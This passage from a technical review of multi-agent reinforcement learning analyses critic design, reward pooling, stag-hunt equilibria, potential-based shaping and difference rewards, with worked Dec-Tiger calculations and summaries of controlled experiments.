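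Errors in the values don't always cancel out in the gradient. Lyu and colleagues show this with policies that have a separate parameter for every history and action. Each component of the gradient then depends on the value of a single history and action, so errors in other values can't offset an error in that one.

### Dec-Tiger

Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, shows how large the error can be. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can listen or open one of the doors. If both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and neither learns what the other heard. In the version that Lyu and colleagues analyse, opening a door ends the episode.

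| Joint action | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door away from the side where they heard the tiger more often, choosing at random after a tie. Each agent then opens the safe door with probability 0.7225 + 0.1275 = 0.85. The first number is the chance of hearing correctly twice, and the second is half the chance of a tie. The expected reward for opening is

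$$0.7225\times 20+0.0225\times(-50)+0.255\times(-100)=-12.175.$$

With two listens at −2 each, the correct value at the start is −16.175.

The tiger doesn't move, so each episode passes through the same state three times. The agents listen on two of these visits and open on the third. A state critic has no record of which visit it is evaluating, so after any listen it allows a two-thirds chance of another:

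$$Q(s,\text{listen})=-2+\tfrac{2}{3}\,Q(s,\text{listen})+\tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175)=-18.175.$$

This value includes three listens on average, although the agents only ever listen twice. By symmetry, it is the same whether the tiger is on the left or the right, so it does not depend on any belief about where the tiger is.

The error is only 2 points at the start, but it grows as the agents gather information about where the tiger is. After both have heard the tiger on the left twice, it is on the left with probability 0.999, and opening the right-hand door together is worth 19.93. Listening once more at this point is worth 17.93, but the state critic's value for it is still −18.175. Lyu and colleagues give 19.93 for listening, which omits the 2-point penalty.

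The same game contains a pair of histories of the kind the proof needs. If both agents have heard left and then right, their belief is fifty-fifty again, as at the start. Another listen would now break the tie and lead straight to opening a door, so it is worth −2 − 12.175 = −14.175, compared with −16.175 for listening at the start. The state critic gives listening a value of −18.175 in both cases.

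The paper's appendix does this calculation with a general discount factor and sets the factor to 1 at the end. The paper's model formally requires a factor below 1, but the argument still holds because every episode ends after three steps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the state critic would value the first listen at about −14.30, and the correct value would be −13.66.

In tasks without a fixed end, the probability of a history given a state depends on how much time has passed, which a state critic isn't given. Baisero and Amato conclude that the state value, which averages over visits to a state, is generally ill-defined, and that the target may keep changing as a critic is trained to predict it. Lyu and colleagues make the value well-defined by weighting each visit by its discount, but it still isn't necessarily correct.

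### From wrong values to wrong updates

When the agents listen, the state stays the same, so the advantage from a state-value critic, without discounting, is

$$W=-2+V(s)-V(s)=-2,$$

whatever they hear. A joint-history critic's value changes a great deal after the first listen. It rises from −16.175 to −1.00 if both agents heard the same side, and falls to −52.67 if they heard opposite sides, because they are then likely to open different doors.

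Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, predicts that a state critic would lead the agents to skip listening and guess which door to open. The values support this in some comparisons. Listening only once and then opening a door is worth −2 − 12.175 = −14.175, slightly better than opening an agreed door at once, which is worth −15. The state critic values the listen at −16.175 because it includes a one-half chance of another listen, so it wrongly ranks listening below opening at once.

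But the agents change their policies separately. If one of them opened a door at the start while its partner listened, the team would earn −46 on average. Both critics still assign listening a much higher value than that, so the missing credit alone doesn't show that a trained team would stop listening.

How much bias reaches the policy also depends on how the program uses the critic. If it weights updates by $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, as COMA does with a state critic, the whole error enters the gradient. Training the critic on full returns changes the error without removing it. In the policy with two listens, the critic would then value a joint listen at −15.175, the average of −16.175 and −14.175, at every point in the episode.

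If the program instead weights updates by the full return and subtracts $V(s)$ only as a baseline, the state critic causes no bias, however inaccurate it is, because the state doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take. PPO programs with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 fall between these two cases.

### When the bias is small

A state critic is exact if the state determines what every agent observes and every policy depends only on the latest observation. The state then determines the probability of each current and future action, so the earlier history adds no information. This holds even if many states look alike to the agents. Baisero and Amato prove a stricter case for a single agent, in which each observation corresponds to exactly one state. They remark that such a problem isn't really partially observable.

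Reacting only to the latest observation is not enough if observations are noisy. In Dec-Tiger, two agents that opened doors based on the last sound would still act differently in the same state, depending on whether they had heard correctly.

In practice, the condition only has to hold roughly. Lyu and colleagues describe tasks in which agents with memory could do little better than agents without it. In one, two agents must meet on a grid, and each observes only its own position. The best plan is to walk to an agreed square and wait, which needs no memory. In many StarCraft battles, each unit observes everything within a certain range, and what lies beyond that range rarely affects the unit's best action. This helps explain why state critics do well there. The condition is more likely to fail in tasks where agents must seek out information and then remember it.

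### Adding the histories back

A history-state critic receives the joint history as well as the state. The history determines how the agents will behave and the state determines how the environment will respond, so the critic has both of the things a state critic confuses. Its values average to the correct ones:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\mid\mathbf{h}\,\big].$$

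The expected gradient is therefore the same as with a joint-history or local critic. The proof uses the same averaging argument as for those two critics, but also averages over the state. This works because the agents choose their actions without access to the state, so their actions are independent of the state given the joint history.

The extra input makes updates noisier if the program weights them by exact action values. Lyu and colleagues prove that

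$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{history-state})\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}(\text{joint-history})\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}(\text{local}).$$

One situation in Dec-Tiger shows the whole ordering. Agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left once, and both agents are about to listen a second time. The table gives the weight each critic would assign to agent 1's listen action.

| Tiger | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Local | Joint-history | History-state | State only |
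|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | −14.175 | −1.00 | 0.96 | −18.175 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | −14.175 | −1.00 | −63.79 | −18.175 |
| Either side | Right | 0.255 | −14.175 | −52.67 | −52.67 | −18.175 |
| **Mean** | | | **−14.175** | **−14.175** | **−14.175** | **−18.175** |
| **Variance** | | | **0** | **507** | **599** | **0** |

Most of the noise comes from agent 2's history. The state adds more only in the rare case where both agents have heard the tiger on the wrong side and are about to open the wrong door together.

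The state critic has no variance here, but its mean is wrong. Lyu and colleagues prove that when a state critic is unbiased, its gradient has at least as much variance as a joint-history critic's. Their example is a barista who must serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers. If both preferences are equally likely, the correct value of serving tea is 0. The state critic instead gives 1 or −1 depending on the customer's preference, which is a variance of 1.

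As with the joint-history critic, the ordering doesn't carry over to state-value baselines. A baseline that includes the state can remove luck from the advantage, as the joint baseline did with the full and empty boxes.

### Why the noisiest critic may still learn best

Despite this ordering, Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task, because real critics are never exact. To predict returns from histories alone, a network must learn which of many past observations matter, using only noisy rewards. The state often contains the relevant information in a few numbers. They think the smaller critic error usually makes up for the noisier updates.

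Researchers disagree about why the state helps. Baisero and Amato argue that the state can't help by giving the policy better information, since the correct gradient depends only on history values. They conjecture that the state works as a hint about the belief, and that a state drawn at random from the belief would do as well as the true one. The claim about the random state is right for exact values, because the values for the two states have the same average and variance.

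A critic that is still learning is a different matter, because its training rewards come from the true state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, point out that, on average, returns vary less once the history and the state are both known than when only the history is known:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid h,s)\mid h\big]\le\mathrm{Var}(G\mid h),$$

where $G$ is the return. A history-state critic can therefore learn from cleaner examples. A state drawn at random wouldn't have this effect, because the rewards don't depend on it. This gives the true state an advantage that the hint explanation misses, although Ebi and colleagues note that lower variance doesn't guarantee that a network will find the values easier to learn. Amato calls the exact reason unclear.

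The single-agent experiments by Baisero and Amato at least show that a history-state critic can learn the value of information. They trained agents on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per method. In two versions of a task called Heaven-Hell, an agent must choose between two exits after visiting a priest who reveals which one is good. Only agents with a history-state critic learned to solve it. At the fork between the exits, the history-state critic gave a higher value if the agent had already visited the priest, while the state critic gave the same value either way. The state critic was competitive in only one of the eight tasks.

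### Theory since 2025

A critic that receives more information than its actor is called asymmetric, and the extra information is called privileged. For years, the theory showed which asymmetric critics give a correct gradient but not why they should learn faster. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a reason to expect faster learning when the critic is a linear function of its inputs.

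Their agent has a fixed, limited memory, such as its last few observations. Different histories can leave the same memory behind, which is known as aliasing. Suppose an agent in Dec-Tiger remembers only the last sound. "Left" could then mean that it has listened once, and the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, or that it heard right and then left, and the odds are even. The paper bounds the error of each critic after a finite amount of training:

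$$\text{memory only:}\quad \varepsilon_{\text{td}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$
$$\text{memory and state:}\quad \varepsilon_{\text{td}}+\varepsilon_{\text{app}}+\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

The first three terms cover limited training data, the limits of a linear function, and a mismatch between the situations where the critic makes predictions and those it learns from. The aliasing term measures how far the belief based on memory is from the belief based on the full history. It disappears when the critic also receives the state, because the current state and memory together are enough to predict the next state and memory under a fixed policy. Neither is enough alone, which is why a state critic fails in Dec-Tiger, as does a critic with a poor memory.

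The bound on the policy's performance also loses its aliasing terms, but another term may grow because the policy update has to fit state-dependent advantages with a function of memory and action alone. The error in this fit includes the advantage's variation across states that share a memory, the same extra variation that makes history-state updates noisier. The paper compares upper bounds, so it identifies a source of error that using the state removes but doesn't prove that the asymmetric method always learns faster. It also leaves the variance of the critic's error to future work.

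Ebi and colleagues prove that the critic can receive any state-dependent signal alongside the agent's history, instead of the full state, without biasing the gradient. The signal can even be the action that an expert with full information would take. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or beat the full state while containing less information. Theory is less advanced for other uses of privileged information. According to *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026), there is still no detailed explanation of why such information helps world models, which are learned simulators of the environment.

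The analyses by Lambrechts and by Ebi concern a single agent, but the result on unbiased gradients extends to teams. From one agent's point of view, teammates with fixed policies are part of the environment, and their histories are part of its hidden state. Joint-history and history-state critics therefore add different kinds of privileged signal to the agent's own history. Each agent's gradient is correct for the team's current policies, even if all the agents then update at once.

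The finite-time bounds are harder to extend to multiple agents learning together, because they apply to an agent learning in an environment that stays the same throughout training. Each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and they change as they learn.

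## Theory: partly aligned rewards and reward shaping

When agents have their own rewards, the designer must choose both whose reward the critic predicts and what the critic sees. Whichever reward it predicts, the critic can be centralised or independent.

| What the critic sees | Predicts the agent's own reward | Predicts the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's history | Independent learners with individual rewards | IPPO with a shared reward |
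| Information from all agents | MADDPG | COMA and MAPPO |

Replacing independent learners trained on individual rewards with MAPPO trained on a team reward changes both the critic and the reward. If the team then does better, researchers can easily mistake an effect of the reward for an effect of the centralised critic.

### Pooled information and pooled reward

Let $J_i$ be agent $i$'s expected return from its own reward, and let $Q^i$ be the corresponding action value. Lyu and colleagues state the equality of expected gradients for a shared reward, but the averaging argument behind it never uses the fact that the teammates receive the same reward. It therefore also gives

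$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,u_i\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[Q^i_i(h_i,a_i)\,u_i\big]=\nabla_{\psi_i}J_i.$$

A critic that sees every history and action but predicts only agent $i$'s reward still pushes agent $i$ towards a higher return for itself, exactly as a local critic would. Pooling the rewards changes the goal:

$$\nabla_{\psi_i}\sum_j J_j=\nabla_{\psi_i}J_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla_{\psi_i}J_j.$$

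The extra terms measure how agent $i$'s behaviour affects the other agents' returns. A critic that predicts only $J_i$ cannot supply these terms, however much information it receives.

Suppose each of two robots can use 1 point of battery charge to save its partner 3 points. If the partner helps, a robot earns 2 by helping too and 3 by refusing. If the partner refuses, it earns −1 by helping and 0 by refusing. Even if a centralised critic learns all four values perfectly, each robot will still learn to refuse, because helping lowers its own reward by 1 whatever the partner does. Both then earn 0 when they could have earned 2. With pooled rewards, helping raises the total by 2 regardless of the partner's choice, so each robot can learn to help with only a local critic.

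The exact equality does not apply to MADDPG, but each of its critics also predicts only its own agent's reward, so it does not account for that agent's effect on the others.

### The stag hunt

Unlike the agents in the battery example, whose interests conflict, the agents in a stag hunt agree on the best outcome but can still fail to reach it. Two hunters choose at the same time whether to hunt stag or hare. Each earns 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes for hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for stag alone earns 0. If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its own policy alone.

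If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare earns 3. A hunter with only its own reward therefore prefers stag when $p>3/4$. Now let the hunter add $w$ times its partner's reward to its own. Stag is better when

$$\underbrace{4p(1+w)+3w(1-p)}_{\text{stag}}>\underbrace{3+3w(1-p)}_{\text{hare}},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{3}{4(1+w)}.$$

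With full pooling ($w=1$), the threshold falls to 3/8. Hunters who both start at even odds move towards stag only if $w$ is greater than 1/2. For softmax policies, the expected gradient for the stag preference at even odds is $(2w-1)/4$, which is −0.25 with individual rewards and +0.25 with pooled ones. Replacing the local critic with a centralised one doesn't change these expected gradients.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) analyse this kind of weighting in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. They give an agent's own reward the weight $1-\alpha$ and its partner's the weight $\alpha$, so $w=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, and the requirement $w>1/2$ becomes $\alpha>1/3$. In their model, each agent chooses the best response to its beliefs about its partner and updates those beliefs after each round. They prove that raising either player's $\alpha$ widens the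 range of starting beliefs that lead to joint stag hunting, so a designer who controls only one agent can still make that outcome more likely.

A larger range may still exclude the actual starting point. Suppose only hunter 1 adds its partner's reward to its own, at full weight, and both hunters start with a 1/2 probability of hunting stag. Hunter 1's probability then rises and hunter 2's falls, at first equally fast. Hunter 1's has to reach 3/4 before stag becomes worthwhile for hunter 2, but hunter 2's only has to fall to 3/8 before hunter 1 also starts moving towards hare. With softmax policies, exact gradients and small, equal steps, both end up hunting hare unless hunter 1 weights its partner's reward at more than about 1.27 times its own. Weights above 1 are risky, though, because an agent that cares mostly about others may learn behaviour that hurts itself without raising the total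 reward, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out.

Pooling doesn't remove the poor equilibrium. If one hunter is going for hare, the other lowers the total from 6 to 3 by switching to stag, so joint hare hunting remains stable at $w=1$. The problem gets worse in larger groups. If all $N$ hunters must take part to catch the stag, and each earns 4 when they do, full pooling makes stag worthwhile only when

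$$p^{N-1}>\frac{3}{4N}.$$

The threshold is exactly 1/2 for three hunters and about 0.62 for five. Five hunters who start at even odds therefore drift towards hare, even though each learns from the group's total reward.

### Noise from other agents' rewards

Pooling also makes each agent's learning signal noisier. Suppose ten robots work at separate stations, and each robot's reward varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$. A robot that learns from the sum of all ten rewards instead of its own gets a signal with variance $10\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, so it needs roughly ten times as many attempts to estimate its gradient as precisely. The other nine rewards add only noise, because the robot's actions don't affect them.

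For a general weight $w$, the variance is $\sigma^2\big(1+(N-1)w^2\big)$. With two agents and $w=0.6$, the variance is $1.36\sigma^2$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ under full pooling, and the weight is still above the 1/2 that the stag hunt requires. A designer might therefore prefer a partial weight when the rewards are noisy.

A critic can remove some of this noise. An exact local action value averages over the random variation in the other robots' rewards, although the critic has to learn that average from the noisier totals. A joint baseline can subtract the part of the others' rewards that can be predicted from their histories. Individual rewards avoid the problem and are easier to learn from, but as Du and colleagues point out, they leave many poor equilibria.

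### Markov potential games

Independent learners with separate rewards have a convergence guarantee in one class of games. In a Markov potential game, a single function $\mathcal{P}$ of the joint policy tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs, $\mathcal{P}$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own return. Each agent's return is therefore the sum of $\mathcal{P}$ and a term $g_i$ that depends only on the other agents' policies:

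$$J_i(\pi)=\mathcal{P}(\pi)+g_i(\pi_{-i}).$$

With a shared reward, the team's return can itself serve as $\mathcal{P}$, so pooling always produces a potential game. Some games with partly aligned rewards also qualify. The stag hunt has this potential:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 0 | 3 |

The potential is highest when both hunt hare, even though both would earn more from stag. If each hunter adds $w$ times the other's reward to their own, the potential when both hunt stag becomes $1+4w$, which exceeds the 3 for both hunting hare when $w$ is greater than 1/2. The gradient at even odds reverses at the same weight.

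*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games. Each agent follows the gradient of its own return, which is also the gradient of $\mathcal{P}$ with respect to that agent's policy, so the separate updates together perform gradient ascent on $\mathcal{P}$. Where no small change to the policies can raise $\mathcal{P}$, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

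In an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, no agent could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. With exact gradients, the agents pass through one within a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. With gradients estimated from samples, the bound is proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64 instead of 4. The exact-gradient bound also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$, so raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that bound about 100,000 times larger.

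Later papers improved these rates. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound that doesn't grow explicitly with the number of states, and reduces the exponent for sampled gradients from 6 to 5. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) analyses natural policy gradient, which scales each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. The paper proves that the number of updates eventually grows only as $1/\epsilon$, provided each agent can evaluate its policy exactly.

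None of these theorems guarantees the best equilibrium. In the stag hunt, an outcome where both agents hunt hare satisfies them, even though both would get a higher reward by hunting stag together. The theorems also assume that every agent observes the true state and that policies depend on that state alone, so they don't apply to robots that each observe only part of the state.

### Convergence under partial observability

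Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give what they believe is the first convergence proof for independent learners under partial observability. Their agents use only a window of their most recent observations and actions, and they never communicate. The proof needs several conditions:

- Each agent has its own part of the state, which only its own actions affect and only it observes. The agents influence one another solely through their rewards.
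- The rewards at every step have a potential. A shared reward meets this condition.
- Old observations lose their influence on an agent's belief at a steady rate $\rho$ per step, so a window can stand in for the full history.
- Every observation is possible in every state, and training visits the important windows often enough.

Using a window of $m$ steps in a task of $H$ steps adds at most $8H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$ to the equilibrium error when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a task of 20 steps with $\rho=1/2$, where returns can reach 20, a window of 15 steps adds less than 0.2 to the error. Longer windows are more accurate, but the agents need more data to learn what to do after each one. The total resources needed grow faster than a polynomial in the required accuracy, but not exponentially with the number of agents.

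The first condition excludes many team tasks. Two robots carrying one box affect the same object, and both agents in Dec-Tiger listen for the same tiger. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, allow such connections but let the agents share some of their information while they act. Their bound on the average equilibrium error assumes exact advantages. Part of the bound shrinks as training continues, but the part that comes from compressing the history into a limited memory does not.

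### Games without a potential

Rewards can have a potential in every state while the game as a whole has none. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. Whatever the agents do, agent A earns 2 points per step in the first state and agent B earns the same in the second. The state stays the same if their actions match and switches if they don't. In the first state, A therefore benefits from matching and B from differing, and in the second state this is reversed. Whatever pair of actions they choose, one of them can do better by switching.

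Gradient learners can cycle indefinitely in such games. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reviews earlier proofs that this can happen with simultaneous updates when one player's gain is the other's loss, even if the gradients are exact. A centralised critic that predicted each agent's own reward wouldn't stop the cycling, because it wouldn't change the expected gradients. Pooling the rewards would stop it in the two-state example, but only because the total is always 2, which would leave the agents nothing to learn.

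Policy-gradient learners that start near an equilibrium can still move away from it and end in a cycle, as *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) shows in examples from a standard control model with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. However, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, prove that policy gradient converges with high probability if it starts near an equilibrium that meets a stability condition. The condition roughly requires the agents' combined gradients to point back towards the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't establish whether learners that start elsewhere will reach the equilibrium, and it too assumes that every agent observes the state.

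A better algorithm is unlikely to solve the general problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a whole class of problems that have no known fast method. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites a proof by Etesami that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each agent controls only its own state and the transition probabilities are known.

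Researchers therefore often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint policies under which no agent could gain on average by committing in advance to a different policy of its own. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, show that independent learners who observe the state can reach one in less than exponential time, even if the game has no special structure. But the guarantee applies to the mixture of policies used during training, so the final policies may not be an equilibrium.

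Even when learning converges, it may favour the safer outcome. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players choose the action with the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. In the stag hunt with individual rewards, that action is hunting hare.

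### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds training rewards to those of the task. If two robots earn a point only when their box reaches a shelf, they may try thousands of times before they earn anything. A bonus for partial progress would let them start learning sooner, but if it is badly designed, they can end up pursuing the bonus instead of the task. For example, robots that earn a bonus whenever the box moves closer to the shelf could collect it repeatedly by moving the box back and forth.

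Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, such as minus the box's distance from the shelf, and adds

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward at each step. (This $\Phi$ depends on the state and is unrelated to the potential $\mathcal{P}$ of a potential game.) Without discounting, moving the box from 5 metres away to 4 earns +1 and moving it back earns −1, so going back and forth gains nothing. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

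$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state doesn't depend on any agent's policy. The other term vanishes in an endless discounted task if $\Phi$ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can remove it by setting the final state's potential to zero. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) applies this reasoning to games. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping does not change the ranking of an agent's own policies, so its best responses stay the same. Shaping therefore does not change the set of Nash equilibria, even if only some agents receive the extra reward or each agent has a different potential. Bonuses that are not potential-based can create new equilibria, including ones in which the agents fail on purpose.

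Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. In their test game, agent 1 chooses between a safe route that earns 9 and a route where both agents must pick the same action. Matching earns 10 and a mismatch earns $-10$. While the agents match only about half the time, the second route earns about 0 on average, and in some runs agent 1 gives it up before the pair has learned to match. A potential that favours this route makes agent 1 overestimate it for a while, which gives the pair time to learn. In their experiments, a good potential raised the rate of optimal play from 72% to 100%, and one that favoured mismatches lowered it to zero.

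Shaping has a more limited effect on policy gradients. It changes the return from step $t$ onwards by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which doesn't depend on the action the agent is about to take, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the stag hunt, no potential can move the threshold of 3/4 for agents with exact gradients, but weighting the partner's reward does. In practice, shaping can still influence PPO through its critic. If $\Phi$ uses only information that the critic receives, shaping is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to the critic's initial estimates. A good potential then provides useful advantages before the critic has learned much, and this change in the early advantages may lead agents to a different equilibrium.

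The proof still holds under partial observability. A training program with access to the true state can calculate $\Phi(s)$ even though the agents can't, and the terms cancel as before. Agents that learn without a simulator need a potential based on their own observations, which Devlin and Kudenko say also preserves the equilibria.

### Difference rewards

Potential-based shaping gives earlier feedback but doesn't show which agent earned a team reward. Difference rewards do, because they subtract what the team would have earned with agent $i$'s default action $c_i$:

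$$D_i=R(s,\mathbf{a})-R(s,c_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Suppose three robots collect supplies from rooms A, B and C, worth 6, 2 and 3 points. The team earns a room's value once, however many robots go there. Robots 1 and 2 both choose A and robot 3 chooses B, so the team earns 8. Each robot's default action is to stay idle.

| | Team reward | Team reward if this robot stays idle | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
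| Robot 1, in A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot 2, in A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot 3, in B | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Every robot receives the shared reward of 8, but the difference rewards show that one of the robots in A is redundant. If robot 1 moves to C, the team's reward rises from 8 to 11 and robot 1's difference reward rises from 0 to 3. Both increase by 3 because the subtracted term doesn't depend on robot 1's own choice. Coordination can still fail. If robots 1 and 2 move to C at the same time, the team loses the reward for room A and gets only 5.

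In a one-step task, the subtracted term is a baseline, so difference rewards give the same expected gradient as the team reward, often with much less noise. They would leave the threshold in the pooled stag hunt at 3/8.

Difference rewards are harder to calculate in tasks with several steps. Suppose robot 1 opens a door, and at the next step robot 2 carries a box through it and earns the team 10 points. If the program calculates a difference reward separately at each step, robot 1 gets nothing. Opening the door earned no immediate reward, and when the team earns the points, the door is already open whether or not robot 1 stays idle. To credit robot 1 with the 10 points, the program has to calculate how the rest of the episode would have gone if the door had stayed shut.

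Computing a difference reward requires the true state, the other agents' actions and a simulator or learned model of the reward. COMA's critic can replace the simulator, but credit assignment is then only as accurate as the critic. A robot that learns alone in the field usually has none of these. Difference rewards can let each agent run an independent learning algorithm, but the rewards must still be calculated centrally.

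### Information missing when the agents act

Changes to the reward can help with sparse feedback, credit assignment and the choice between equilibria. They can also encourage agents to gather information they can obtain. A robot that can tap its box to check whether it is full may rarely do so, because the benefit comes later. A potential that rises once the robot's history includes a tap would reward tapping immediately, but the robot would lose this gain by the end of the episode.

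A training reward can't give an agent information it can't obtain or remember. The agent chooses its action based on its own history, so changing the reward only changes which of the available policies it learns. In the Guess Game, where each agent must match an observation that only its partner receives, every pair of policies earns 0 on average. Pooling, potential-based shaping and difference rewards all leave that average at 0. If the agents could share their observations, they would earn 10 every time.

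Memory also limits what agents can learn. Yang and Doan trained two agents to share a radio channel that carries only one transmission at a time. With the same reward, agents that reacted only to their latest observation failed to learn the task, while agents given a short record of recent steps, including their partner's observations, made progress.

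## Controlled experiments on small tasks with known best solutions

In a small enough task, researchers can work out good joint behaviour before training begins. If the trained team falls short, they can compare its behaviour with that solution and often find where it went wrong. They can also change only what the critic sees, keeping the agents and the learning rule the same. Most of the experiments below have two agents in a one-step game or on a small grid. These experiments are useful for finding the causes of problems, but they provide little evidence of how often the same problems occur in large teams.

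### Early experiments with Q-learning

Tan tested whether simulated hunters benefit from each other's observations. A hunter normally received only the position of the nearest prey within its own visual field. In one version, a hunter with no prey in sight received its partner's sighting, converted into the receiving hunter's coordinates. With the widest visual field, hunters that shared sightings caught prey faster during training and in tests afterwards. With the narrowest, they did worse in training than hunters that shared nothing, and no better in the tests. A short-sighted partner lost track of the prey too soon for the other hunter to learn to follow its reports.

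In a harder version, a hunter could catch prey only if its partner was also beside it. Independent hunters learned to run straight at the prey. When there were two prey, they sometimes chased different ones, since neither hunter could tell whether its partner was nearby. Hunters that also observed their partner's position learned slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn, but they soon overtook the independent hunters. Hunters that shared sightings as well learned even more slowly at first but achieved the best final results. Observing the partner helped even with a single prey, which suggests that these hunters had learned to approach from useful directions.

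Tan's hunters could still use the extra information after training, whereas agents trained with a centralised critic lose it. His results therefore show the value of having extra information while acting.

Claus and Boutilier's comparison was closer to the modern one, since their joint-action learners observe the partner's actions and keep a separate value for every pair of actions, much like a joint-history critic. In one game, two agents earned 10 if their actions matched and nothing otherwise. Over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly and joint-action learners did only slightly better. A joint-action learner chooses an action by averaging its values, weighted by how often the partner has taken each action, which gives roughly the value that an independent learner learns directly. The policy-gradient theory of 2021 relies on the same averaging.

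Their penalty game shows how risk affects the outcome. Each agent has three actions, and the team earns:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Second action** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Third action** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The penalty $k$ is zero or negative. Against a partner that chooses at random, the first and third actions each earn $(10+k)/3$ on average and the second earns 2/3, so the second looks best when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to −100. The agents reached an outcome worth 10 less often as the penalty grew, and at $k = -100$ they were almost certain to settle for 2. Independent and joint-action learners showed the same general pattern.

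In the Climb Game, the Q-learners initially favoured the pair of third actions. Because they continued to explore, they later moved to the pair of second actions, worth 7, but never reached the pair worth 11.

### Local and joint-history critics compared

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for actor-critic methods. They tuned the settings by grid search and ran each method 50 times on the Climb Game and 20 times on most other tasks. The table lists the tasks that best show where the two critics fail or differ.

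| Task | What the agents have to do | With local critics | With a joint-history critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb Game | Both choose the first action, for 11 | Settle on 5 | Settle on 5 |
| Move Box | Carry a box together to a near target (+10) or a far one (+100) | Choose the near target | Choose the near target |
| Dec-Tiger | Listen for the tiger, then open the safe door together | Perform better | Stop listening and open an agreed door at once |
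| Cleaner | Split up and cover two paths through a maze | Perform better | Both take the longer path |
| Antipodal, Cross, Find Treasure | Reach target locations, coordinating for a few steps | Reach the best solution reliably | Fail to reach it in some runs |
| Capture Target | Reach a moving target at the same moment | Hold up better as the grid grows | Fall behind as the grid grows to 12 by 12 |

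The two critics performed about equally well on most of the other tasks, including pushing small boxes, meeting at a common goal, chasing prey and fighting a few easy StarCraft battles.

The theory predicts the Climb Game result. A fully joint controller reached 11 in the same experiment, so the game was not too hard to learn.

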